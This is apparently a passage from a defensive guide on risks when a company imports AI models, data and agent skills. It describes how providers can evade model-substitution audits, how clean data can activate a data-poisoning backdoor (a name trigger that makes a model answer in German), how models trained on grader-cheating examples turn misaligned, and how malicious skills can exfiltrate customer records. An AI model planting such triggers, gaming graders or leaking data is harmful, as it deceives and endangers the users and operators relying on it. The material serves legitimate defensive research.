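A dishonest provider can also make substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider might recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix answers from the real model and a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and compares the service's responses with those from a local copy of the real model.

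Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also use a local copy, so their test works only when the provider claims to serve an open-weight model. For each reply, they calculate how surprising the text would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the model's average surprise at that point, and σ² is the variance. Honest providers use different temperatures, which shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for this. It then counts the replies with z above 3. A count above a threshold is evidence of substitution, and that threshold is between five and eight out of 200 replies, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

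Across 26 endpoints with ordinary settings, the test's false-alarm rate for honest providers was never above 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents per test.

The test was weak at detecting a swap for the previous release of the same model. It caught 33% of these swaps in one setting with short replies and none in another with long replies. Providers that had rounded the weights to four bits also passed almost every time on short replies. An importer could therefore use the test to catch a swap for a very different model, but not to show that the provider serves the exact version or precision it advertises.

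Mei and colleagues also ran the rank-based test on short replies, and it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. They had adapted it to allow for the same range of honest settings as their own test, so the result may not reflect how well the original version works.

The company should save a set of replies when it admits a hosted model, run a cheap change test often, and repeat its competence and tool tests if the change test raises an alarm. It should also repeat the competence and tool tests on a schedule, because even sensitive change tests can miss a change that affects only some requests.

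### Harm from combinations

Parts that pass their own tests can still be harmful together. Clarke and colleagues showed this with training data in November 2026. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, made for other users without the instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

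The clean data had created a backdoor. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears with the same task, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂)]

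The number of poisoned examples is n₁, the number of clean ones is n₂, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The researchers chose these constants as an illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the theory.

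The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading. With these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that instruction were misaligned, such as hostile or harmful. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a mixture with normal answers. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate was only 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

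These experiments used small models and data that the researchers had poisoned themselves. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. But an importer often has similar data of its own. If the software company mixes downloaded examples of database code with its own, its own examples could provide the contrast that makes a backdoor work.

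The company should therefore test a model trained on the final mixture, as well as one trained on the imported data alone. It should look for any feature, such as a name or a standard opening, that appears throughout the imported examples but not in its own, and include it in the test prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features or making them the same across all the data, but they haven't tested whether this works.

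Skills can combine in a similar way. Suppose one skill can only read customer records and another can only send email. An agent with both can email the records to a stranger, and one skill might contain instructions to do so. A malicious skill may also be given a name like a trusted skill's so that the agent picks it by mistake.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent already has 20 skills, one more creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. SIGIL instead limits what skills can do together. When an agent loads several skills for one request, it can automatically use only the permissions that all of them declared, and it needs the user's explicit approval for anything else. In the example, the agent would have to ask before sending the email.

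Shen and colleagues report that this rule stopped 90.2% of attacks in a test with 33 malicious skills. They mention only one missed case, which would mean a rate of 97%, so the exact figure is unclear. The rule can't stop an attack that stays within the shared permissions, and they don't claim that it stops skills from influencing each other through the text the model reads. It could also produce many approval requests for harmless combinations, and people soon stop reading such requests. The company can reduce the number of requests by loading only the skills that a task needs.

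An agent that remembers earlier work can change even when nobody installs anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than intended. For example, a customer might ask the company's agent to merge two accounts without sending a confirmation. If the agent saves this as a general rule, it may later skip the confirmation for everyone. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether removing a bad memory also removes what the agent has since derived from it. The company should keep dated copies of the agent's memory so it can restore an earlier one, and run its regular tests with the current memory loaded instead of an empty one.
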